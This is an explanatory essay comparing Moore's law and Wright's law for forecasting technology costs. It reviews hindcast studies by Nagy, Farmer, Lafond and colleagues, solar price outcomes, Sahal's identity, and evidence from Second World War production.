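# Moore's law versus Wright's law in statistical technology forecasting

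## The 2013 test of Moore's law and Wright's law on 62 technologies

Moore's law and Wright's law are hypotheses about how fast a technology's unit cost falls. Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. Under the general form of Moore's law, unit cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate particular to each technology. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total produced to date, doubles. Analysts use both to forecast costs, especially in energy. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level use the same kind of extrapolation when they extend trends in computing power.

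*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the first rigorous comparison of the two laws on a large body of data, though both laws were already decades old. It used data on 62 technologies. Wright's law performed better, but by such a small margin that the details of the test matter a good deal.

### What Wright and Moore observed

Wright's law is the older of the two. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, pointed out in 1936 that airplanes got cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. According to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, the cost was proportional to the inverse of the number built, raised to some power. *Technology Performance Curves to Inform Government and Private Investment* (Roberts, 2024) traces curves of this kind back to work in the 1920s on the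 labour cost of airframes.

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, wrote about integrated circuits in 1965. He observed that computing power per dollar was growing exponentially, which meant in effect that the cost per transistor was falling exponentially. The popular version of his law is about the number of components on a chip, and accounts differ on how fast that number doubles: MIT News gives 18 months, while Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give two years. For the general form the discrepancy is harmless, because each technology gets its own rate:

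cost = B exp(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. If m = 0.10, a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in roughly seven years. Farmer and Lafond estimate m at about 0.50 for transistors (a fall of 39% a year), 0.10 for solar modules and 0.02 for aluminium, whose cost would take 35 years to halve at that rate.

Wright's law has production where Moore's law has time:

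cost = B x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and w determines how strongly cost responds to it. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the fall per doubling is 1 − 2^(−w), or 20% when w = 0.32. A product that costs $100 after the first thousand units costs $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand. Each doubling takes twice as many new units as the one before, so at a factory making a steady thousand units a year, the first 20% cut would take one year, the next two more and the one after that four more. Under Moore's law, the cuts would come at equal intervals however much the factory made.

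Both laws become straight lines on logarithmic scales, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If Moore's law holds, the logarithm of cost plotted against time is a line with slope −m. If Wright's law holds, the logarithm of cost plotted against the logarithm of cumulative production is a line with slope −w. Fitting either law to a record of costs therefore means finding the best straight line through the data points.

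People usually associate Moore's law with the idea that progress comes with time, regardless of research spending. They associate Wright's law with "learning by doing", in which production is a proxy for effort and people get better at making something as they make more of it. If learning by doing explains falling costs, a government can make a technology cheaper by getting more of it built. Farmer drew that conclusion when the study came out, telling the reporter that "we have more control over these things than we might think". But a forecasting contest can't establish this, because a formula can track costs well without including what drives them.

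### The data and the six formulas

Nagy and colleagues used the Santa Fe Institute's public Performance Curve Database, which they assembled from research articles, government reports and market research. They required each technology to have yearly figures for both cost (or price) and production, covering at least ten years without gaps and measured in a unit whose function stayed the same. Otherwise, they included whatever data they could find. The 62 series run from 10 to 39 years each and cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a residual category. The technologies include beer, aluminium, solar cells and memory chips.

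The 2013 test compared six formulas from earlier literature. Each expresses the logarithm of unit cost as a linear function of one or two quantities, plus noise.

| Formula | What the logarithm of cost depends on | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | Progress comes with time |
| Wright | Log of cumulative production | Learning from everything made so far |
| Lagged Wright | Log of cumulative production up to the previous year | The same, one year late |
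| Goddard | Log of annual production | Economies of scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Log of annual production, and log of cumulative production up to the previous year | Scale and learning together |
| Nordhaus | Time, and log of cumulative production | Time and learning together |

Goddard's formula assumes that unit costs fall only because larger plants produce more cheaply, not because of learning. If an industry shrank, costs would rise again under Goddard's formula but keep falling, more slowly, under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that annual production rarely drops by much in the database, so the data can seldom be used to tell the two hypotheses apart.

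### How the hindcasts worked

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method by fitting it only to data from before a past date, then comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward. For example, one of the solar series in the study runs from 1977 to 2009. To hindcast from 1990, the researchers fitted each formula to the data from before 1990 by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. They then extended the line to each later year up to 2009 and compared it with the recorded cost. They repeated this from 1991 and every other possible starting date, for every formula and technology.

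The score for each forecast is the difference between the logarithm of the actual cost and the logarithm of the predicted cost. A forecast of double the true cost is therefore as bad as a forecast of half, and errors for products as different as aluminium and memory chips can be compared on the same scale. The logarithms appear to be in base 10, since a chart caption in the paper equates an error of 10^0.5 with a prediction about three times too high.

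Averaging the scores would not be enough to rank the formulas. Errors grow with the forecast horizon (the number of years between the making of a forecast and the date it is about), and long series supply most of the long-horizon forecasts. Errors also overlap heavily. A forecast for 2005 made in 1990 and one made in 1991 share nearly all their data, so they tend to miss in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues dealt with this by building a statistical model of the errors themselves. They took the size of each logarithmic error, ignoring its sign, and then its square root, because the square root grew with the horizon in close to a straight line:

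root error = (a_law + a_tech) + (b_law + b_tech) × horizon + noise

Each law has its own intercept and slope. Each technology shifts both by amounts that don't depend on which law is used. The model treats these shifts as random draws from a common distribution instead of estimating each one separately, which reduces the number of free parameters from 620 to 16. The noise term accounts for the overlap between forecasts by making two errors more strongly correlated the closer their starting dates and target dates are.

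This model included only five laws. The researchers dropped Nordhaus's formula because it fitted the past well but produced large, erratic errors on years not used in the fit. This pattern is typical of overfitting, in which a formula that is too flexible fits the accidents of the data. Production in most of these industries grew roughly exponentially, so the logarithm of cumulative production, log x, was close to a straight line in time, say gt. The formula's two terms, at + c log x, then reduce to approximately (a + cg)t. The data determine the sum a + cg but barely constrain a and c separately. A fit can therefore combine a huge positive a with a huge negative c, match the past well, and go badly wrong as soon as production departs a little from its trend. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who proposed the formula, had warned that it is difficult to separate learning from other sources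 of change.

### The ranking

That left 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of the five formulas. The formulas gave very similar results, with intercepts between 0.16 and 0.19 and slopes between 0.024 and 0.028 a year.

Squaring a root error and raising 10 to the result gives the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low. With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025, the root error at ten years is 0.42. Its square is about 0.18, and 10^0.18 is about 1.5, so a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The factor is about 1.2 at five years and 2.8 at twenty. Many individual forecasts did worse, and the average error is also somewhat larger, because squaring the average root error gives less than the average of the errors themselves.

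Wright's law gave the best forecasts overall, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew faster with the forecast horizon under Moore's law, but the difference was only borderline significant at the 5% level. Goddard's formula had a significantly higher error intercept than any other, so it did worse at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that cumulative production carries information that annual production lacks. Even so, Goddard's formula was never far behind, and they conclude that economies of scale probably account for much of the predictability. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula had errors that grew significantly faster with the horizon than those of Wright's law, its lagged version or Goddard's formula. The researchers attribute this faster growth to the formula's extra parameter, a problem that affected Nordhaus's formula more severely.

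Jessika Trancik, one of the four researchers, told MIT News that "some of the proposals do markedly better than others". That description fits Nordhaus's formula but overstates the gap between Wright and Moore. With the intercept held at 0.17, the typical error at ten years is a factor of 1.47 for the lowest slope in the group and 1.59 for the highest.

Forecast error depended far more on the technology than on the choice of law. The technology-specific shifts ranged from about −0.10 to 0.17 in the intercept and from −0.018 to 0.015 in the slope, roughly ten times the spread between laws. With the intercept again held at 0.17 and these slope shifts added to 0.025, the typical error at twenty years ranges from a factor of about 1.25 to nearly 9. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the technologies that were easy to forecast.

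### How much weight the ranking can bear

All the forecasts in the test start from the fitted trend line rather than the latest recorded cost, so even a forecast for next year begins with any gap between the two. Nagy and colleagues knew they could start from the last data point instead, but they used trend lines because earlier writers had presented the laws that way and because the errors were more stable. Farmer and Lafond, one of whom had worked on the 2013 study, later objected that this made short-term forecasts less accurate on average, and they reformulated Moore's law as a random walk that starts from the current cost.

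Units are a harder problem to fix. A transistor in a modern chip is very different from the separate component sold in the 1960s, and a television set still counts as one unit even though it has improved enormously. Where quality rises, cost per unit understates progress. Farmer and Lafond, working with a very similar data set, say that if they dropped every questionable example they would have little data left. They argue that bad units add noise, so cleaner data would probably make the forecasts look better. That seems right for the overall size of the errors, and there is no obvious reason why bad units should favour either law.

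The make-up of the database is more worrying. Of the 66 series that Farmer and Lafond used, most of them from the same database, 43 are chemicals, including many plastics and solvents. The chemical data end abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Nagy and colleagues hoped that biases would be random and cancel out across many independent data sets, but dozens of series from one industry, one era and one book are not very independent. Farmer and Lafond found that their basic results held up when they removed parts of their data. However, those results concern how errors grow under Moore's law, so they don't show that the close ranking between Wright's law and Moore's law would hold up too.

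When the study appeared, Nordhaus also objected that technologies that failed in the market never enter the data, so the laws are of little use for very young ones. "History is written only about the victors," he told the reporter. The ten-year minimum makes this worse, because it excludes an energy technology that died after four years. The database does include some less successful technologies. Of Farmer and Lafond's 66 series, 13 show no statistically significant fall in cost, and nuclear electricity, which survived long enough to be recorded, got more expensive. But an investor looking at a new energy technology can't know whether it will survive that long.

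The most serious problem with the narrow win for Wright's law is that its hindcasts used information a real forecaster would not have. Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone, but Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production, and a forecaster in 1990 does not know how much the world will have produced by 2005. For Wright's law and every other formula in the table except Moore's, the hindcasts used the production that actually occurred. A real forecast would need a forecast of production first, as Nagy and colleagues acknowledge, and their scores leave out any error that step would add.

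The missing error, which comes from forecasting production, can be substantial. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, someone who forecasts twice the actual cumulative production will put the cost 20% too low, on top of any error in the law itself. Wright's law led by so little that an error of this size could easily put Moore's law ahead.

Nagy and colleagues had one reason to expect Wright's law to forecast better than Moore's law over longer periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and colleagues, 2011) examined six information technologies, five of them with records going back to the nineteenth century. It rejected a plain exponential for all six because their doubling times were getting shorter. Moore's law with a constant rate may therefore be a decent approximation over a few decades but a poor one over a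 century. The 2013 data could not test this because no series was longer than 39 years.

Thirteen years later, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still describe the choice between the two laws as an open question. They call the laws the best statistical methods anyone has found for forecasting average global costs from past data. For their main projection of solar and wind costs to 2050, they extended the trends over time, noting that Wright's law would have required them to assume a scenario for future production.

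## Farmer and Lafond's formula for how forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond used a simple model of how costs move to derive how forecast errors should grow, then checked the result against thousands of hindcasts. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a curve to the errors of their hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond's formula produces a distributional forecast, which gives probabilities for a range of future costs instead of a single number. It covers only Moore's law, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) has a matching formula for Wright's law.

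### Why they replaced the trend line

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of unit cost in year t. In these terms, the trend line of the 2013 test is:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative when costs fall. The shock e(t) affects only year t. If a shortage raises a product's cost to 20% above the trend line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

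Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's log cost equals the previous year's plus the drift and a random shock. The shocks accumulate because nothing pulls the cost back to its old path, so a product that becomes 20% more expensive than expected will, on average, stay 20% above that path. The standard deviation of the yearly shocks, K, is the technology's volatility.

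Statistical tests can distinguish the two models only with much longer records than the 15 or 20 data points typical here. Farmer and Lafond therefore compared the models' forecasts, and the random walk's were more accurate. The random walk also explains why errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. If costs scattered around a fixed line, someone who knew the line could forecast twenty years ahead as accurately as one year ahead.

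### Deriving the formula

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. (The letter m stood for the rate of decline in Moore's law above; from here on it is this number of changes.) The changes add up to the total change over the period, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes today's log cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. The actual log cost will be today's plus τ times the true drift plus τ new shocks. The difference is the error:

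error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of τ new shocks

If the shocks are independent, their variances add, so τ new shocks contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Past shocks tell us nothing about future ones, so the two parts also add:

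variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. With five past changes, the bracket is 1 + 0.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 20 + 80 for one twenty years ahead. At twenty years, four-fifths of the variance comes from error in estimating the trend, even if the trend never changes.

The forecaster also has to estimate K. In a short record the estimate will sometimes be much too low, and the errors will then look huge by comparison. To account for this, the formula uses Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, and multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m = 5 but only 1.06 when m = 37.

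If the model is right, dividing any forecast error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m should give a draw from the same distribution, whatever the technology and the horizon. A single test can then combine the error of a two-year forecast for beer with that of a fifteen-year forecast for transistors.

### Shocks that carry over

The independence assumption turned out to be wrong. In most of the series, a year in which costs fell unusually fast tended to precede another. Part of the reason may be that yearly figures are averages over the year, which can create this pattern even in a pure random walk. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock recur in the next:

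y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

They kept the same simple forecast as before, because using θ to improve it cut the errors by only a few percent. But θ matters a good deal for the size of the errors to expect:

variance of the error = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

Setting θ to zero gives the first formula. With a long record and θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond chose, the variance at long horizons is nearly double that in the first formula, so a typical error in log cost is almost 40% larger.

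The individual series were too short to estimate θ reliably for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond looked for one value for all of them. They first averaged the estimates for individual technologies, after removing eight that looked faulty, and got 0.25. They also tried candidate values of θ in simulations. For each value, they simulated thousands of data sets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, and ran the whole hindcasting exercise on each. The simulated forecast errors came closest to the real ones at θ = 0.63.

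This means they tuned θ on the same errors they then used to test the model, so passing the test is weaker evidence for it. In the model's favour, the error curve fits well across twenty horizons, even though θ is a single number that mostly raises or lowers the whole curve. But the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that θ partly captures something else that makes errors larger. Farmer and Lafond also doubt that one θ can be right for every technology.

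Sudden changes of trend are a likely candidate. The data contain several clear cases, which Farmer and Lafond neither modelled nor removed. The pooled errors therefore include the resulting misses, and a θ matched to those errors makes some allowance for them. Because this allowance is an average over past technologies, it will be too large for a technology whose trend holds and too small for one whose trend is about to break. A forecaster can't use the formula to determine which case applies. Someone with a specific reason to expect a break, such as a physical limit, has to widen the range by judgment.

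### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran the test on the 53 of their 66 technologies whose fall in cost was statistically significant. They set m = 5, so each forecast used only six years of data. They deliberately accepted poorer forecasts in order to leave more years to test on. Hindcasting from every possible date gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

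Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, and after rescaling they nearly followed a single distribution, close to Student's t. Because forecasts from neighbouring years overlap, Farmer and Lafond judged the fit against simulated data with the same overlaps. The model passed this test with θ = 0.63 but failed with θ = 0.25. The version with independent shocks failed badly, since it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

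Farmer and Lafond also tried longer records, up to m = 16, and errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that trends are fairly stable, because if drifts changed often, old data would be misleading and a longer record would help less.

The number of forecasts makes the test look bigger than it is. A series contributes forecasts roughly in proportion to the square of its length, and the record for American milk is 79 years long. The series lengths imply that milk supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. At the twenty-year horizon, nearly half the forecasts are about milk. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight doesn't change the results qualitatively, which helps, but the twenty-year results still come from only nine technologies.

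At long horizons, costs also fell slightly less than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias is small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence that it is real, but the evidence comes from fewer technologies as the horizon grows.

### What the 13 dropped technologies would have changed

The decision to drop 13 technologies is harder to defend. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, and they used each technology's full record to pick them. A forecaster partway through a record could not have done that. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably fail the significance test and be dropped, even though a forecast made at the halfway point would have been badly wrong. The excluded technologies include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year, along with crude oil, corn and gas pipelines.

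The formula doesn't require costs to fall, so it might fit some of the 13 excluded technologies well. But excluding them probably makes the forecasts look more accurate, and the shortfall in progress at long horizons would probably be larger with all 66. Farmer and Lafond's check that their results survive the removal of data can't test the effect of this exclusion, because it used only the 53 technologies they had kept.

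The selection also affects their most surprising finding, that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. Across the 53, a straight line relates the two closely:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87), or 73% with both quantities on logarithmic scales, which reduce the influence of a few very fast-improving technologies such as DNA sequencing. However, a significance test excludes technologies whose volatility is large compared with their drift. These would sit far above the line, so including them would weaken the relationship. Corn, for example, has a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times what the line predicts.

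Technologies that improve fast really do have large shocks, so the relationship is unlikely to be only an artefact. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect it. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulates inventions as combinations of earlier ideas. Its simulation also has noise in proportion to the rate of improvement, which the paper treats as an established fact about technologies.

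### From cost errors to years

For transistors, for example, the drift is −0.50, the volatility is 0.24, and the record contains 37 yearly changes. The median forecast over ten years is a fall of 5 in log cost, which makes transistors about 148 times cheaper. With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.15 in log cost, or a factor of about 3.2. There is therefore roughly a two-in-three chance that transistors will be between 47 and 470 times cheaper after ten years.

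That is a wide range for a cost forecast. But people often want to know when a cost will reach some level, as AI forecasters do when they extend trends in computing power. Dividing the error in log cost by the yearly fall in log cost converts the error into years of trend, which gives 1.15/0.50 = 2.3 years. A forecaster who relied on only the last 16 changes would have an error factor of about 3.6, or 2.6 years.

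The table applies the same calculation to two slower technologies, using the full record for each.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Median fall in ten years | One standard deviation, as a factor | The same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | 1.5 | 19 |

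Aluminium's cost is the most predictable of the three, but the date it will reach a given cost is the hardest to predict, because its cost changes so slowly that a modest forecast error equals decades of progress. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have more volatile costs, which narrows the gap in date error between fast and slow technologies but doesn't close it. For technologies exactly on the fitted line, the error in a ten-year forecast would be about 4 years at a drift of −0.50 and about 8 years at −0.02.

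The conversion is rough. Uncertainty about a future cost grows with time, so the range of dates when the cost might reach a given level extends further after the expected date than before it.

### How the solar forecasts turned out

Both studies included a forecast for solar power. Nagy and colleagues extended a trend fitted to 1977–2009 and expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. The range reflects the average size of past errors and is not a confidence interval. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

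The US government had set a target of 10 cents for home solar in 2020, before subsidies. According to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* (2021), home systems were 93% of the way there in early 2020. If they started at about 50 cents in 2010, they had reached about 13 cents. The forecast was probably in 2005 dollars, which Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2026) uses for what appears to be the same series. In those dollars, 13 cents is about 10 cents. The outcome was inside the forecast range but roughly 60% above the central forecast, or between four and five years behind it.

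Module prices had fallen 85% in a decade, while the cost of a whole home system had fallen 64%, so the panels were not to blame. *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark* (Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2021) put a home system at $2.71 a watt in early 2020, of which the module, at the factory gate, was only $0.41. Much of the rest was labour, permits, sales and overheads, which got cheaper more slowly. Once the fast-improving part of a product is cheap, the parts that improve slowly make up most of the cost, and the total falls more slowly. This may also be one reason why costs in the pooled test fell less than long-horizon forecasts predicted.

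Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of the module alone, starting from $0.82 a watt in 2013. Their method implies a median of about $0.25 in 2025, with a one-standard-deviation band from $0.11 to $0.56, all in 2013 dollars. The actual world price was far lower. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap, gives an average spot price of $0.09 at the end of 2025. That is about $0.065 in 2013 dollars, since US consumer prices rose by about 38% over those twelve years.

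This price is 1.6 standard deviations below the median forecast, and the model gave about a 5% chance of a price that low or lower. On the median path, modules would not have become this cheap until about 2038, about 13 years later than they did. One miss of this size doesn't refute the formula, since one technology in twenty should beat its median forecast by at least this much. But it does show that a median forecast gives little information about a technology as volatile as solar.

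How well the forecast did also depends on where the modules were sold. In the US, which has import tariffs, buyers paid $0.28 a watt in November 2025, or about $0.20 in 2013 dollars, according to PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November*. In Europe, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, report average prices of $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for two-sided ones, or about $0.11 and $0.20 in 2013 dollars. These prices are all below the forecast median, but by much less than the world spot price. The US government's series, EIA's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22*, fell from $0.75 in 2013 to $0.39 in 2022. After inflation, that is almost exactly the 10% a year that Farmer and Lafond projected. The world spot price is probably the fairer comparison, because tariffs affect prices for reasons unrelated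 to the technology.

The module price may not be a fair measure of cost, though. At the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, but they shipped 706 that year. Dardour and colleagues describe Chinese manufacturers selling modules for close to or below what they cost to make. Prices like that can't last. ITRPV attributes a small price rise in 2025 to Chinese market regulation.

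The random walk has trouble with a temporary glut because it treats every shock as permanent. The same problem came up in the late 2000s, when expensive materials had pushed solar prices above their trend. Nagy and colleagues' trend line implied a sharp drop back, and industry experts agreed that the high prices would be short-lived. According to the EIA, American module prices fell from $3.49 in 2008 to $0.75 in 2013, about three times as fast as the long-run trend. A random walk started in 2008 would have predicted about $2.10 for 2013. The random walk makes better forecasts across many technologies, but the old trend line did better for solar in 2008.

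## Why the two laws usually agree, and what happens when production leaves its trend

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts use only past costs, while Wright's law also uses production. In the 2013 hindcasts, Wright's law barely beat Moore's law, even though it was given the true future production figures. This is mostly because the two laws give the same forecast when production grows exponentially.

### Sahal's identity

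Suppose that log cost changes at a steady yearly rate μ (the drift) and that cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g:

cost = B exp(μt)

x = A exp(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into the first removes time altogether:

cost = B (x/A)^(μ/g)

If cost changes exponentially at rate μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, cost follows Wright's law with exponent w = −μ/g, as Devendra Sahal first pointed out in 1979. While both trends hold, the logarithm of cost forms a straight line when plotted against either time or the logarithm of cumulative production, regardless of which one drives the change in cost.

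*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimated the two rates and the exponent separately for 51 technologies, so the identity can be checked. The table shows five of these technologies.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly growth in log cumulative production | Ratio | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
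| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The ratio matches the exponent closely for the first three. It does worse for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly.

The exponent depends on how fast production grows, so its value can look strange. Milk, whose series tracks performance instead of cost, has an exponent of 2.59. Taken literally, that means an 83% improvement with each doubling of cumulative production, but at milk's growth rate a doubling takes about a century.

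### A retest with future production known

A new round of hindcasts used the same 51 technologies, which are the 53 from Farmer and Lafond's test minus DNA sequencing, which has no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow. The retest treated Wright's law as a random walk too, with each year's change in log cost equal to −w times that year's growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock with a permanent effect. Each forecast used six years of data, and the Wright's law forecasts again used the production that actually occurred.

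Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. Its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

An earlier test by Alberth (2008) found Wright's law vastly superior, but it used different data and forecast over one to six doublings of cumulative production instead of a number of years. Two larger tests have since found the near tie again, but they share most of their data, so the second adds less support than it seems to.

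### Why cumulative production behaves like a clock

Adding up production smooths it. If production grows 10% a year, cumulative production is about ten times a year's output. When a slump halves output for a year, cumulative production still grows by about 5%. For production that follows a random walk with growth rate g and volatility σ_q, the retest paper derives an approximate volatility for the growth of cumulative production:

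σ_x = σ_q × √tanh(g/2)

At g = 0.10 the square root is 0.22, so growth in cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as growth in production. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.26 for production but only 0.04 for cumulative production.

Records rarely start with the first unit ever made, so the researchers estimated earlier production by assuming that it had grown exponentially at the rate seen in the record. This assumption also smoothed the data. For slow-growing products, the estimate is a large part of cumulative production, so it may make the two laws look more alike than they were.

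The variance formula for Wright's law shows what uneven growth would contribute. With K now the standard deviation of the shocks around Wright's law, it is:

variance of the error = K² × [τ + (τ²/m) × f]

f = (future growth)² / [(past growth)² + σ_x²]

Here growth means the average yearly growth of log cumulative production, τ is the forecast horizon and m is the number of past changes. If growth is constant, f equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for Moore's law. If past growth was erratic, f is smaller, because a slope is easier to estimate from points that are spread out.

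The growth of cumulative production varied by more than two-thirds of its average in only six of the 51 technologies. These six are the best natural test in the data, and their results are mixed. Moore's law fits better for laser diodes, wind turbines, polystyrene and black-and-white televisions, judged by the size of the unexplained yearly changes in cost. Wright's law fits much better for titanium sponge and very slightly better for magnesium. This four-to-two split means little because it comes from fits to past data, on records of 12 to 39 years.

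The two laws give very different forecasts once production leaves its trend. Suppose solar module production had followed the rates in the table and then annual production had stayed constant. Cumulative production would rise about fourfold in the next ten years, so Wright's law would predict a price fall of about 40%, while Moore's law would predict 70%. After twenty years, the predicted falls would be about 50% and 91%.

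### Mistaking time for learning

Sahal's identity also means that a good fit to Wright's law is poor evidence of learning. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, raised this problem for the climate and energy models that rely on experience curves. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his argument as two equations:

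cost = C × x^(−b) × exp(−at)

demand = D × cost^(−ε) × exp(dt)

Here b is the true effect of experience and a is the rate of progress that would happen anyway, for instance because of advances in other industries. Demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If production meets demand and grows exponentially, someone who plots cost against cumulative production will find this exponent:

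w = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

The fitted exponent equals the learning exponent b only when a, the rate of outside progress, is zero. Suppose there is no learning (b = 0) and outside progress cuts cost by 5% a year. Demand grows 10% a year on its own and another 5% because the product gets cheaper (ε = 1). The fitted exponent is then 0.05/0.15, or one-third, which implies that cost falls about 20% with each doubling of production, the classic figure for an experience curve. A government that paid for an extra doubling on this basis would expect costs to fall by 20%, but the extra production would not lower them.

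In this example, output grows partly because the price falls, so causation also runs from cost to production. Adding time as a second variable is the obvious remedy for the rest of the problem, but the estimates then tend to become unstable, as they did for Nordhaus's own formula in the 2013 test. According to Lafond and colleagues, Nordhaus's estimates of the experience effect change more than tenfold when he adds a time trend.

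### American factories in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need production that rises and falls for reasons other than price. Lafond and colleagues found a good approximation in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders then depended on battlefield needs. In 1943 a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

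Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943, dropped sharply by the following spring and never fully recovered, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Economies of scale can't easily explain this continued fall in labour. It fits Wright's law, since cumulative production was still growing, but it also fits steady progress over time. The researchers needed many products with different production histories to distinguish between these two explanations.

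They assembled three data sets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archives, mostly for vehicles. The second has production records and two unit costs, one early and one late, for each of 523 military products. It comes from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for War Department contracts.

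The main method for the monthly series was to regress the change in log cost on a constant and on the growth of log cumulative production. The constant captures progress that comes with time. A similar method for the second data set used the change between its two dates. The correlation between time and experience ranged from 59% to 86%, compared with over 90% in earlier data on the chemical industry.

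| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 army branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Labour hours, for example, fell 6.6% a month, and time contributed 2.2 percentage points of that. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". Monthly output made almost no difference once the researchers had allowed for both. This fits poorly with the 2013 study's suggestion that economies of scale account for much of the predictability of costs.

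The evidence that experience lowers costs is fairly strong, at least for labour hours, where the effect holds under most changes of method. The even split is much less secure. When the researchers fitted levels of labour hours instead of monthly changes, time contributed only about 0.4 points a month, or 6% of the total fall. They preferred monthly changes because the errors in the levels were strongly correlated from month to month. That choice is reasonable, but the estimated share depends heavily on it. Other plausible assumptions about production before the war also raise time's share to as much as 70%. In the contract data, the experience effect disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the margins of error are wide.

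It is also unclear what "time" stands for. A fall of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year, far too fast for ordinary background progress across manufacturing, so it probably includes changes specific to the war, such as new machinery. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson's finding that labour productivity in building Liberty ships, the mass-produced wartime cargo vessels, rose mostly because shipyards had more capital. They also had no product-level data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and could have inflated both effects.

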